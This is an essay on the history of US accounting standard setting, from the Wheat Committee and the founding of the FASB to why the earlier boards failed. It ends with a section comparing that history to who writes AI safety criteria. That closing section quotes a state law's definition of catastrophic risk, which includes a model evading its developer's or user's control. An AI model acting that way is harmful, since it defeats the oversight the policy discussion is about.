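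- Leading accountants would stop volunteering their time and might become little more than advocates for their clients.
- The SEC had no authority over most private businesses, charities, banks or insurance companies. If it wrote the rules, either Congress would have to extend its powers or the country might end up with two or more sets of standards.

In 1971 Congress overruled the private board that was then writing the rules, which weakens the argument that keeping the work private would protect it from political pressure. A private board might face less everyday pressure from politicians, but it could not protect a rule that enough companies wanted Congress to block.

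The committee's point about private businesses is more persuasive. A bank lending to a family firm also needs to compare the firm's accounts with those of other firms, and the APB's Opinions applied to that firm as long as its auditor belonged to the Institute.

The SEC also told the committee that it preferred a private board, as did the New York and American stock exchanges. The committee noted that the SEC used its small accounting staff for day-to-day work and had little chance of getting the money to hire many more accountants. The committee did not permanently rule out a government takeover, but thought nobody had yet shown that one was necessary.

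The committee said private standard setting needed two things, a tradition of setting standards and a well-organised profession that took a central part in the process and was anxious to make it work. It said accounting had both. The Institute had been issuing recommendations since 1939, and its members audited the companies that had to follow them. A private board has no power over companies, so without such a profession it would have needed another way to get its rules applied.

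Even with both prerequisites in place, the committee thought a private board would succeed only if companies, accountants, the SEC and the public accepted its standards. It set five conditions for this:

1. The board must be independent and objective, and people must be able to see that it is.
2. The people who prepare, audit and analyse accounts must take a significant part in the process.
3. The board must issue standards only after a public procedure in which it hears all interested parties and considers their views.
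4. The standards must be good. They need persuasive reasoning, consistency with agreed objectives, room for professional judgement where appropriate, and evident usefulness to investors and the public.
5. Auditors must support the standards when they report on companies' accounts.

Independence and participation can conflict. A member of the APB told the committee that company finance executives should have no part in setting standards, because they would be measuring their own performance, like a baseball batter calling his own balls and strikes. The committee replied that the batter could still have a say in the rules of the game. That is fair, but an executive who helps write the rules may still favor ones that make his own performance look better. The committee had a better answer, which was that an executive would have to leave his company before joining the board.

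### The old board and the new one

The committee proposed three new bodies. A Financial Accounting Foundation would raise the money and appoint the members of a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which would write the rules. An advisory council of about 20 people would advise the board on which subjects to take up, suggest experts for particular projects and comment on drafts. To keep any one group from dominating the council, the committee limited each occupation to a quarter of the seats.

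| | APB in 1972 | FASB as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18, part-time | 7, full-time |
| Pay | None from the Institute | $75,000–$100,000 a year |
| Other business ties | Members stayed with their firms, companies or universities | None during their term |
| Who could serve | Only members of the Institute | Four accountants from public practice and three others with experience of financial reporting |
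| Term | Three years, renewable once | Five years, renewable once |
| Who appointed them | The Institute's president, with its directors' approval | The Foundation's trustees |
| Votes needed to issue a rule | 12 of 18 | 5 of 7 |
| Who paid | Mostly the members' firms, and the Institute | The Foundation, from money it raised |

The committee chose the word "standards" because many of the APB's Opinions had little to do with principles in the usual sense. A method of calculating earnings per share, for example, is not a fundamental truth about accounting.

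The new voting rule, which required five of seven votes, was slightly stricter than the APB's two-thirds rule. Critics had blamed the old rule for weak compromises, but the committee thought a bare majority would produce too many rulings that lacked wide support. Under its proposal, any three members could block a standard, so the four accountants could not pass one on their own. The committee was counting on the new members, who would have no clients, to have better reasons for disagreeing than the APB's members sometimes had.

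The trustees could remove a board member early only for permanent disability, misconduct or a similar cause, so a member would not lose his job for voting against his former firm's wishes. The committee expected most members to return to their old occupations after five or ten years. This would keep the board in touch with business, but a member who hoped to go back to his firm still had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

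Independence also had a legal advantage. People who lost money because of a private body's standard could sue under the antitrust laws, and Wheat and colleagues found that such suits had succeeded where the standard served to reduce competition or injure others in the market. A standard would be easier to defend if the members who set it had no commercial interest in the result.

The Foundation was less independent of the Institute than the board was of the audit firms. The Institute's president would be one of the Foundation's nine trustees, and the Institute's directors would appoint the other eight. Four would be practising accountants, and the directors would choose the other four from nominees of organisations of financial executives, management accountants, financial analysts and accounting teachers.

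Most of the trustees' decisions needed six votes, so the Institute's president and the four practitioners could not appoint a board member by themselves but could block an appointment. The committee openly defended this link to the Institute because it thought auditors would enforce the new standards only if they still saw the board as part of their profession's work.

### What would it cost?

The APB looked cheap because most of its cost did not appear in the Institute's accounts. Wheat and colleagues estimated the full annual cost:

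| | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Cash spending by the Institute, 1971–72 budget | $668,000 |
| Time given by Board members and their assistants: 40,000 hours at $50 | $2,000,000 |
| Members' meeting and travel expenses | $125,000 |
| Total | $2,793,000 |

The Institute earned back about $260,000 of this by selling publications. The total depends heavily on the $50 rate, but 40,000 hours a year is about the work of 20 full-time people, so the "part-time" Board was already using more labour than one might expect of a seven-member board with a modest staff.

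The committee expected the new structure to cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year. A more detailed budget at the end of its report gave a wider range of $2.3 million to $3.2 million, after subtracting income from publication sales. The budget included $500,000 to $650,000 for the salaries of research staff and consultants, roughly twice the entire budget of the Institute's existing research division.

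The full cost would therefore hardly change, but the new arrangement would need about four times as much cash as the Institute was spending. Firms that had lent the Board their partners' time would now have to contribute money instead. At the public hearing, one of these firms, Haskins & Sells, offered $1 million over five years.

The committee let the trustees decide how to fund the board but thought voluntary contributions were the most practical way to begin. It also considered having the stock exchanges collect a fee from listed companies in proportion to the market value of their securities, but doubted the exchanges would agree, because other good causes might then ask for the same thing. Thirty years later Congress funded the FASB with a similar fee. Until then, the new board had to rely on donations from people with an interest in its decisions, and paying its members full-time salaries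 did not remove that weakness.

### The options the committee rejected

Several experienced firms and accountants wanted two boards, one for basic concepts and another for applying them. The committee thought the boards would argue over which questions were basic. It quoted the APB's chairman, Philip Defliese, who said nobody could tell whether a broad principle was sound until they tried to apply it.

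Defliese gave the example of convertible bonds. Suppose investors pay $1,000 for a bond that would be worth $850 without the right to exchange it for shares. In theory, the company has borrowed $850 and sold that right for $150. The Board had unanimously told companies to split the price this way, then withdrew the rule because it was impractical and sometimes gave bizarre results.

Others wanted a separate body to hear appeals, similar to the accounting court Leonard Spacek had proposed in 1957. The committee found that some supporters hoped to overturn rules they disliked, which would have meant going through the whole process twice, while others wanted exceptions for companies in unusual circumstances. Public companies could already ask the SEC's chief accountant for an exception, and the committee suggested only that the SEC publish its important rulings.

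Two critics proposed that the Board's rules should take effect only after the SEC had adopted them. This would have prevented the embarrassment over the investment credit, because the Board could not have announced a rule that the SEC then declined to support. The committee worried that the proposal would cause delay and turn standards that left room for judgement into rigid legal rules. It also feared that able people would lose interest if the SEC could rewrite their work. But the SEC could already overrule the Board after it issued a rule, so this last objection was mainly about how often the SEC would do so.

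The last proposal was to make the board an official agency like the National Association of Securities Dealers, a private body that regulated its members under a federal statute. The Association could suspend or expel a dealer, which might end his business. To copy this arrangement, Congress would probably have had to make every accountant who practised before the SEC join a single organisation supervised by the SEC.

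The committee thought the SEC would extend its control from accounting rules to auditing standards and professional ethics. It preferred to rely on the profession's sense of responsibility. In 2002 Congress gave the SEC much of that control over the auditors of public companies by creating the PCAOB, but left the FASB private.

### The FASB opens

The Institute moved quickly. Its Council adopted the proposals in May 1972, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Francis M. Wheat, 1921–2000* (2000). The same month, a special committee reported on how to carry them out, in the AICPA's *Report of Special Committee to Implement the Wheat Report* (1972). The new board's authority began on 1 July 1973.

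The APB kept working during the transition. Wheat's committee had recommended that it finish any Opinion it had already published in draft and pass its other projects to the FASB. The APB issued ten more Opinions after the end of 1971, nearly half as many as in its first twelve years.

The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 – present)* reports that the committee's proposals were substantially implemented. It also reports that until 2002 public accountants gave most of the contributions that supported the FASB, companies gave substantial amounts, and investors and other users of accounts gave very little.

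### Rule 203 binds the auditors

The Institute was already revising its code of ethics when the Wheat Committee reported, and the draft included a new Rule 203 on departures from the APB's Opinions. The committee supported the rule and asked the Institute to extend it to the FASB's standards. The Institute's members had narrowly rejected a weaker change in 1969, but they approved Rule 203, which Zeff dates to 1973.

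Rule 203 ended the discretion that the 1964 bulletin had left to auditors. An auditor could no longer state that accounts followed GAAP if a departure from a standard materially affected them. The only exception was when, in unusual circumstances, following the standard would make the accounts misleading. The auditor then had to describe the departure, explain why it was necessary and, if practicable, give its approximate effect.

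If a company charged the loss on its old factory to surplus, for example, its auditor could no longer approve this just because enough respected accountants agreed with the company. The auditor had to show that something unusual about the company made the standard misleading.

The three firms that rejected Opinion No. 2 in 1962 would have struggled to meet this test, because they objected to the Board's treatment of the investment credit in general, and it was common for companies to buy machines.

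### Release No. 150 recognises the FASB

The SEC had used the profession's recommendations since the 1930s without formally committing itself to them. On 20 December 1973, it formally committed itself to treating the FASB's standards and interpretations as having substantial authoritative support, and practices contrary to them as having none. It published this policy in Accounting Series Release No. 150, *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973).

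The SEC's 1938 policy did not accept disclosure as a substitute for such support, so a public company could not avoid a FASB standard by disclosing the departure in a footnote. A few large audit firms could also no longer make a rival method acceptable by supporting it, as they had with the investment credit.

Large (1979), in *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150*, explains that the FASB informally helped draft the release. The FASB suggested wording that would only have assured accountants that its own standards had support. The SEC added that contrary methods had none, which made the release much stronger.

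However, the SEC kept the right to settle problems in individual companies' accounts and to demand information beyond what GAAP required. It also accepted that unusual circumstances could justify departing from a standard, as in Rule 203. The SEC could still overrule the FASB if it disliked a standard, as it had overruled the APB in 1963.

The release also kept the old Bulletins and Opinions in force until the FASB replaced them. This gave companies continuity but preserved the choices those documents had allowed. For example, a shop could still use either FIFO or LIFO because the CAP had accepted both.

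Arthur Andersen challenged the release in 1976. The firm argued that the SEC had unlawfully handed rule-making power to a private group, since each new FASB standard became enforceable as soon as the board issued it. The SEC had also issued the release without asking for public comment. A federal court refused to suspend the release, calling it a way for the SEC to evaluate accounting principles rather than a binding rule. In 1978 the court dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that it had suffered harm that would entitle it to sue.

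Large found the court's description unconvincing. The release said flatly that contrary methods would have no support, which left accountants little choice but to comply. On that reading, it was a rule, whatever the SEC called it. But Large thought the SEC could fix any procedural fault by asking for comments and reissuing the same release, so winning on that point alone might only have gained Arthur Andersen a delay.

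### The Trueblood group chooses a purpose

The Wheat Committee wanted standards to be consistent with agreed objectives, but it left the objectives to Trueblood's group. The group's nine members included Sidney Davidson and Frank Weston, who had both dissented from the APB's Opinion on mergers. The group asked more than 5,000 companies, professional firms, unions and other organisations for their views, and held over 50 interviews and three days of public hearings.

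The group's report, the AICPA's *Objectives of Financial Statements*, appeared in October 1973, three months after the FASB took over. The group concluded that the basic objective of financial statements was "to provide information useful for making economic decisions". The information was for people outside the company, such as investors and lenders, rather than its managers. The group assumed these readers wanted to predict, compare and evaluate the cash they would gain or lose from their decisions.

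Trueblood's group started with the decisions that readers of financial statements make, whereas the Powell Committee had wanted to start from assumptions about business. Trueblood's group wanted each standard to follow from an objective and each accounting practice from a standard, so that anyone could ask whether a practice served its purpose.

Accountants could now ask whether investors would find it more useful for a shop to value its stock at what it had paid or at what it would now pay to replace it, and look for evidence. The objective alone did not settle the question. The group might have wanted readers to see both figures, because it wanted accounts to separate mainly factual information from information that depended on interpretation.

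The AICPA group admitted that no study had identified precisely how people used financial statements to make economic decisions, so it had to rely on assumptions about what they needed. It hoped the FASB would judge proposed standards against its conclusions, but did not ask the Institute to vote to adopt them. The FASB then developed the objectives into a conceptual framework, a set of agreed ideas to guide its standards. According to Zeff, the framework was still incomplete when the board ended this work in 1985.

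## Why did the profession-led bodies fail, and did their successor fare better?

The CAP lasted twenty years and the APB not quite fourteen. The Institute replaced each one after that body had lost the support of many of the people it depended on, but a body can lose support and still have done useful work. Comparing them with the FASB can help test what went wrong, because the reforms of 1973 removed some of the suspected causes and left others in place. The FASB has lasted more than fifty years. Companies have found it harder to influence than the APB, but it has still given way on some of the rules they opposed most.

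### What counts as failure?

Both bodies achieved a good deal. Most of the questionable methods of the 1930s disappeared in the CAP's time, and the APB issued rules on pensions, taxes and unusual losses that companies generally followed. Zeff counts Opinion No. 21 (1971) among the APB's successes because it brought present value, which is what a future payment is worth today, into GAAP. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine for $100,000 and lets the buyer pay in five years without interest. At 8 per cent interest, the buyer's promise is worth about $68,000 now, so the manufacturer has in effect made a $68,000 sale and a loan that will earn it $32,000. The Opinion stopped companies from reporting the whole $100,000 as a sale.

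Neither body was usually able to choose between methods that respectable companies already used. Shops, for example, could pick either FIFO or LIFO in 1939 and still could in 1973.

Critics also disagreed about what was wrong. *Accounting Standard Setting at a Crossroads* (Wyatt 1991) identifies three broad criticisms of the APB: it made too many ad hoc decisions, its process was too closed, and the views of public accountants dominated it. The third complaint came from business, which wanted more influence. But in 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee complained that large companies and their auditors already had too much. No reform could have satisfied both groups, so complaints about the FASB are weak evidence that it failed. Better tests are whether the board could pass rules that powerful companies opposed, and whether companies came to report similar transactions in the same way.

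### Five explanations and what they predict

| Suspected cause | Did it change in 1973? | If it was the main cause, then under the FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Members had ties to clients | Yes | The board should stop giving in to companies |
| Members worked part-time and research was slow | Yes | The board should decide faster, with better evidence |
| The rules did not bind anyone | Yes | Auditors should apply standards they dislike |
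| Companies could appeal to the SEC and Congress | No | The board should keep having to retreat |
| Accountants had no agreed theory | Only gradually, up to 1985 | Disputes should shrink as the theory develops |

### Ties to clients

Arthur Wyatt, who wrote the Institute's 1963 study of mergers and later served on the FASB, blamed clients. He wrote in *Accounting Standards and Professional Ethics* (1988) that auditors had increasingly tried to shape the APB's Opinions to suit particular clients, or to stretch their meaning after they were issued. He thought this was "probably a key factor" in the creation of the FASB.

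FASB members have no clients, and Wyatt judged that their standards reflected the views of seven independent people more than lobbying. He suspected that companies were then demanding more seats on the board because having so little influence frustrated them. Wyatt had served on the board and so had reason to think well of it, but he also named standards that outside pressure seemed to have influenced, perhaps unduly, including those on leases, pensions and the debts of struggling borrowers.

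A dispute from 1986 supports him. Savings and loan associations, which lend money for house purchases, held many old mortgages that had lost value. Their federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, suggested that an association selling such mortgages at a loss could record the loss as an asset and charge it against profit over 10 to 20 years. For example, an association that sold mortgages for $70 million when its books showed them at $100 million would record a $30 million asset. If it had to charge the whole loss at once, it might not have enough capital to stay in business. People at the FASB called this treatment "creating assets out of losses", and the FASB concluded that an association using it could not expect a clean audit report.

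Wyatt expected lobbying to affect the next major standard too, on health care and other benefits for retired employees. Many companies recorded the cost of these benefits only when they paid it, sometimes decades after employees had earned them. In 1990 the FASB required companies to record the cost while employees were still working. The Financial Executives Institute opposed the standard, but Zeff thinks it led companies to manage a huge liability more rationally.

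The FASB also abolished pooling, which the APB had failed to do, but not until 2001, 28 years after the board was founded. In return, the board ended the yearly charge for goodwill. A buyer with $40 million of goodwill no longer had to charge $1 million a year for 40 years, and would record an expense only if the goodwill lost value. Zeff traces this change to a suggestion from a US senator in 2000. Full-time members without clients could go further than the APB, but they still had to bargain.

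### Part-time work and slow research

J. T. Ball, a doctoral student during the investment credit dispute, described the original plan for the APB in an interview for the SEC Historical Society (2011). Researchers "would find the truth", and the managing partners of the large firms would rubber-stamp their findings. On this view, the APB failed because it never had enough time or research to carry out the plan.

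The FASB had both, and it produced about twice as many rules a year:

| Body | Period | Main pronouncements | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1939–1959 | 43 bulletins on accounting | 2.2 |
| APB | 1959–1973 | 31 Opinions | 2.2 |
| FASB | 1973–2009 | 168 Statements | 4.7 |

These counts give a minor amendment the same weight as a major reform, so they measure effort better than achievement. A 1985 review found strong support for the FASB but some concern about how long its procedures took, according to *The Accounting Profession* (1996), a survey by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Reviewers were also told that board members spoke less freely because they had to meet in public. The FASB had opened its meetings in the late 1970s, partly to answer the complaint that standard setting was too closed.

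More research did not settle many arguments either. Waymire and Basu (2022), in *The Social Value of FASB*, count 28 surveys of academic research and 23 research reports that the FASB published between 1973 and 1993. It then stopped both series because its members showed little interest in academic research. John Burton and Robert Sack, both former SEC chief accountants, wrote in 1991 that research had had little effect on the board's decisions, which they thought came mainly from political bargaining.

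### Rules that did not bind

By 1968, Maurice Moonitz was arguing that outsiders had too much at stake to accept technical experts' decisions voluntarily, however eminent the experts or persuasive their research. He took this view even though he had more reason than most to blame the APB for ignoring research, since the board had rejected his. If he was right, the APB needed the power to compel compliance more than a better theory.

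Rule 203 and the SEC's Release No. 150 made compliance with the FASB's standards compulsory. But Wyatt thought auditors had started to look harder for ways around the standards, often because a client, lawyer or investment banker asked them to.

One of Wyatt's examples concerns shops whose rent rises over time. Suppose a department store agrees to pay $100,000 in the first year of a lease, $200,000 in the second and $300,000 in the third. The FASB's standard required it to record an expense of $200,000 every year. Many stores instead recorded what they paid, which raised the first year's profit by $100,000. The question went to a FASB task force made up mostly of practising accountants. Its members could not agree that the rule was clear, but could not identify anything unclear about it. The board finally issued a bulletin that, in Wyatt's summary, confirmed that the rule applied as written.

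In another case, an electricity company wanted to postpone costs that a 1987 standard required it to charge immediately. Its auditors agreed to give a clean opinion, and the company obtained an order from a federal energy regulator to support its method. The SEC refused to accept the accounts. Rule 203 was in force but had not stopped the auditors from agreeing to the departure, so it was the SEC's legal power that enforced the standard.

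Wyatt blamed the reform for some of this behaviour. Auditors had felt some duty to apply rules written within their own profession, but they now talked about "us" and "them". Defenders of the part-time system had given a similar warning in 1971. But Wyatt also wrote that growing competition between audit firms had been increasing the pressure to please clients since before 1973, so auditors might have become less loyal to the rules even if the APB had survived. He gave only examples, which can't show how much of the change was due to the FASB.

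### The Senate staff study and Robert Chatov

The FASB faced a serious challenge within four years of its founding. After a series of corporate failures and revelations of hidden wrongdoing, the staff of Senator Lee Metcalf's subcommittee published *The Accounting Establishment* in December 1976. They found that the eight largest audit firms audited 85 per cent of the companies on the New York and American stock exchanges, and argued that these firms dominated the Institute, which controlled the FASB by choosing its trustees. They wanted the federal government to write standards for public companies and eliminate alternative accounting methods.

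Robert Chatov, a management professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, defended the study at the subcommittee's hearings in April 1977 (U.S. Senate, *Accounting and Auditing Practices and Procedures*, 1977). He thought the root of the problem was the SEC, which had the power to write accounting rules and had given the job away within 27 months of starting work.

Chatov did not think this required corruption or even pressure. A regulator sees the same companies and professionals every day, relies on them for information and exchanges staff with them. Most people can't stay hostile in those conditions, so they look for compromises. Chatov called such a group a "consensus network" and compared the regulator to the network's office staff. He pointed to the merger boom of the 1960s, when the SEC repeatedly warned the APB that it might have to act on pooling itself but never did.

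He therefore predicted that the FASB would behave like the CAP and the APB, taking problems one at a time without seeking uniformity, and that the SEC would never take the lead. He didn't think that paying members to work full-time would change them much, because an accountant who moved from Price Waterhouse to the FASB would bring his habits and loyalties with him.

The Financial Accounting Foundation, the FASB's parent, replied in its *Statement of Position on Study Entitled, “The Accounting Establishment”* (1977). It objected that the Senate staff had used a list of alternative methods from 1965, before the APB and the FASB had removed some of them. It also argued that almost all the scandals in the study involved fraud, weak controls or bad management rather than bad accounting standards, and that the staff had no evidence that a government agency would do better. These are good points,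 though the Foundation had an interest in its own survival. And although the list was out of date, some of the alternatives remained, with LIFO the clearest example.

Congress left the FASB in place. The subcommittee's own November 1977 report made recommendations about audit quality, auditors' independence and illegal acts by companies. After a review, the Foundation's trustees reaffirmed private standard setting, and then reformed the board in 1978. Practising accountants also lost their guaranteed majority. By 1996 only three of the seven members came from public accounting; two came from company finance, one from the investment industry and one from a university.

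Chatov's prediction was too pessimistic. A board that only looked for consensus would probably not have passed the 1990 standard on retired employees or abolished pooling. His theory is hard to disprove, though, because it allows for temporary conflicts within the network. He also expected the SEC to stay in the background, but it overruled the FASB the following year. That decision still let companies keep a choice of methods, and he was right to doubt that the system would produce uniform accounts.

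### Oil wells and the SEC

Suppose an oil company drills ten wells for $1 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it charges the $8 million it spent on dry wells against profit at once and spreads the other $2 million over the years in which the two good wells produce. Under the "full cost" method, it spreads the whole $10 million over those same years, because it had to drill all ten wells to find the two that produce.

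In December 1977 the FASB told all oil and gas companies to use the successful efforts method. Congress had asked for common accounting practices in the industry two years earlier so that it could collect better energy data. But many smaller exploration companies used the full cost method, and they said the switch would lower their reported profits and make it harder to raise money for drilling. In August 1978 the SEC decided to allow both methods. It thought neither gave investors enough information about the value of the oil a company had found, and it proposed a new method, which it later dropped. Zeff reports that the SEC's chief accountant tried again in 1986 to move every producer towards successful efforts, but failed.

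This looks very much like the investment credit dispute of 1963. Although the FASB's members worked full-time and had no clients, and the SEC had formally promised to recognise their standards, companies still got their alternative by going to the SEC.

### Stock options, market values and Congress

Zeff describes the SEC's relationship with the FASB as generally one of mutual respect. He finds that companies and banks that disliked a standard turned to Congress more often from the 1990s.

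Their best-known victory concerned stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares in their company at a fixed price. Suppose a company earned $10 million before paying its engineers. If it paid them $6 million in cash, it reported a profit of $4 million. If it gave them options worth $6 million instead, it could usually report the full $10 million, under a rule the FASB had inherited from the APB. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count the options as an expense. Technology companies protested that this would make it harder to hire people and raise capital, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal.

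The FASB backed down in 1995. It encouraged companies to record the expense of employee stock options but let them put the figure in a note instead. The board admitted in the standard that it had chosen this solution to end a divisive argument and did not think it was the best accounting.

In 2004, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the board made the expense compulsory. Robert Herz, then the FASB's chairman, later recalled in FM Magazine's *Tweedie* that the House of Representatives passed a bill to delay the standard but the Senate did not. The board had the same structure and faced the same question as in 1995, but the political climate had changed a great deal, and since 2002 the board had no longer depended on company donations.

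Banks put the FASB under pressure again during the financial crisis. Suppose a bank owns bonds that cost $100 million, and frightened investors will now pay only $60 million for them. If the bank must use the market price, it reports a $40 million loss and may no longer have the capital its regulator requires. The bank may believe that the borrowers will repay $90 million, and it could be right, but a bank in trouble also has an incentive to overestimate what they will repay.

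In April 2009, after criticism in Congress, the FASB gave banks more freedom to use their own estimates of asset values when there was little trading, and let them leave part of some losses out of net income. An investor advisory panel that the FASB had set up accused it of losing its independence and thought it should have resisted the politicians and lobbyists, according to Accountancy Age's *Investor group says FASB is compromised* (2009).

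The board sometimes won. Zeff notes that it passed a standard on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) even though banks had appealed to Congress in 1997. But in 2020 Congress twice postponed another FASB requirement.

The SEC has also found new ways to influence the FASB. Waymire and Basu recount that in December 2006 the SEC refused to approve the board's budget, and that early the next year it won the power to nominate and interview board candidates. It could do this because the 2002 law had given it a say over the board's income.

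*Securities and Exchange Commission and Financial Accounting Standards Board*, which uses a theoretical model to compare ways of dividing standard-setting between the two bodies, suggests that the SEC may have delegated too little. A model can't settle what happened in 1978, but the idea is plausible, because a board that expects a veto has reason to weaken a proposal before anyone objects. Chatov wanted the opposite, an accounting code written by scholars and passed into law by Congress. The votes on stock options make it hard to believe that such a code would have escaped lobbying. Wyatt mentions that some companies thought they would do better if a government agency set the standards, because they already knew how to lobby officials.

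### Did the conceptual framework remove disputes?

Many accountants thought the APB failed because it had no agreed theory. Chatov partly agreed, since without a theory the board had no guide for choosing between rules. The FASB, which replaced the APB, spent more than a decade developing its conceptual framework. Wyatt explains that the framework was meant to make the standards consistent and to let outsiders check whether a standard came from logical premises or from political pressure.

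Neutrality was one of the framework's central ideas. The board knew that its standards could make some people richer and others poorer, and it invited research on those effects for a 1978 conference. But it committed to choosing the rule that gave investors relevant and reliable information, regardless of who gained or lost.

The stock options dispute shows why the framework did not end the arguments. Supporters of recording options as an expense said the expense was relevant to investors because options were part of employees' pay. Opponents said nobody could reliably value an option that an employee was not allowed to sell. The framework included both relevance and reliability as criteria, but did not specify how much of one to give up for the other. Readers could still use it to judge the result. An expense of zero was almost certainly wrong, and the board's own explanation in 1995 showed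 that politics had decided the matter.

A 2010 change to the FASB's framework also reopened the old quarrel over historical cost. The board replaced "reliability" with "representational faithfulness", which means that a figure should depict what it claims to depict. An auditor can check a building's purchase price against a contract, but an estimate of its current market value is much harder to verify. Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar, argued that the change made it easier for the board to promote market values, and Waymire and Basu largely agreed.

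Wyatt concluded in 1991 that the FASB's two main disappointments had been the framework and a lack of diversity in the board's deliberations.

### Does a single standard setter add value?

Waymire and Basu go further and ask whether investors would be worse off if the FASB lost its monopoly or ceased to exist. Their best evidence comes from a 2018 paper by Urooj Khan and three colleagues, who studied 138 standards that the FASB issued between 1973 and 2009. They measured how far share prices moved around the dates of key decisions, after allowing for market-wide movements, and found no significant reaction for 104 of the standards. The combined effect of all the standards was a fall of 0.07 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

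If the FASB's standards had made companies much more valuable, share prices should have risen when investors learned of the standards. Waymire and Basu also cite a survey in which finance chiefs described the standards as arbitrary rules to obey rather than a way to inform investors.

It is hard to draw a strong conclusion from share prices. Investors may have guessed the board's decision weeks earlier, so that prices had already moved. An average can also hide a real benefit, as it did in the early studies of the 1934 Act. Khan and colleagues did find that the standards helped investors estimate what shares were worth, although Waymire and Basu doubt that investors benefited much from this.

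The study also measured the effect of changing a rule, not the effect of having a common one. If the FASB replaces one acceptable way of recording leases with another, share prices may hardly move, yet investors may benefit greatly from every company using the same method. To measure that benefit, researchers would need a similar economy in which each company chose its own standard setter.

Waymire and Basu accept that common rules could help companies and investors coordinate, but they want evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, which seems fair. In 2009 the Foundation began to review the effects of new standards, but Waymire and Basu say it has come nowhere near measuring their net benefit. If standard setters competed, however, a company might pick the most lenient, much as companies before 1933 could move to a lenient state. But companies that needed outside investors often published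 accounts even where the law was lenient, so competition might work better for companies that are raising money than for those that are not.

The FASB's defenders usually point to its independence rather than to share prices. Dennis Beresford, a former chairman, said in 2013 that the board had achieved "reasonable independence" and had not become subservient to the SEC, business or accountants. The events of 1995 and 2009 justify the qualifier "reasonable".

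### How far can one country's history separate the causes?

Three successive standard setters are a very small sample. The Institute and the SEC gave the FASB full-time members, cut their ties to clients and made its standards binding at almost the same time. The FASB's greater strength could have come from any or all of these changes, and nobody can tell which from the sequence alone. Companies also grew and financial contracts became more complicated, so the APB, had it survived, would have faced different problems in 1990 from those it faced in 1970.

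Comparing disputes under the same body is more informative, because most of the structure stays the same. In the 1965 dispute over instalment sales, the APB dropped a rule that the SEC's chief accountant supported, so the SEC can't have been the only cause of the APB's failures. The members' ties to the retailers and their auditors are a better explanation. The oil and gas case is evidence against this, because the FASB's members had no such ties and still lost.

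Accounting standard setters outside the United States have faced political pressure too. During the financial crisis, the European Commission pressed the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for most other large economies, to relax its requirements on market values. The board's chairman, David Tweedie, considered resigning, and the board made major changes, according to Compliance Week's *IASB chief nearly quit on fair value pressure*. Neither the SEC nor Congress had any power over the board, so American institutions alone don't explain such pressure.

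In his 2025 study of lobbying, Zeff describes 35 cases since the 1940s from the United States, the United Kingdom and the international board. Lobbyists typically objected to the economic consequences they expected from a standard. The cases involve both part-time and full-time bodies, which suggests that companies will fight a costly rule whoever writes it. But because Zeff chose cases in which lobbying occurred, his sample can't show how often boards issued unpopular standards without a fight, or which kind of board resists lobbying best.

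The strongest evidence is for the explanation that companies could appeal to someone with more power than the board. They still could after 1973, and the FASB continued to retreat. Auditors' ties to their clients probably mattered too, because the FASB passed several rules that a board of practising auditors would have found very hard to pass. The evidence that slow research was to blame is the weakest. The FASB had far more time and money for research than the APB, but its members still made little use of the findings.

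## Who writes the criteria for AI safety today?

As of early October 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems still write most of the criteria for judging whether those systems are safe. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their criteria, but the developers choose the tests and decide which results are too dangerous. Illinois will also require a yearly audit, and both of its requirements start in 2028.

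AI safety criteria are the tests, thresholds and measurement methods people use to judge a developer's safety claims. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone attack a hospital's computers has to choose which tasks to give the model and what success rate would be worrying.

### What is in a safety framework?

A developer publishes its criteria in a safety framework, a document that explains which risks it tests for and what it does at each threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include:

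- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies, depending on the test results;
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it protects an unreleased model from theft or tampering;
- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- when it updates the framework.

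The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

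These numbers are easy to apply after a disaster, but before one, a developer has to estimate from test results whether its model could cause that much harm. Under the Act, the developer chooses the tests and thresholds.

Thresholds for the same risk can differ between companies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity risk if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a threshold for models that significantly helped with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their overall cost to a tenth or less.

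Suppose an attack normally takes $1 million of specialists' time. A model that cuts this to $80,000, but needs people to direct every step, would cross Google DeepMind's threshold and might not cross OpenAI's. A model that carries out the attack alone, using $500,000 of computing, would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Google DeepMind's. If each company reported that its model was below its own threshold, a reader could not conclude that the two models were equally safe.

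Two developers using the same definition can also get different results if they run different numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. A developer that stops after ten may honestly report that its model never succeeded.

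### Developers can change their own commitments

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported the same month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change is serious. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful developer may reach the same dangerous capabilities almost as soon. But a competitor's progress does not make a model any safer, so the new condition does not measure the model's danger.

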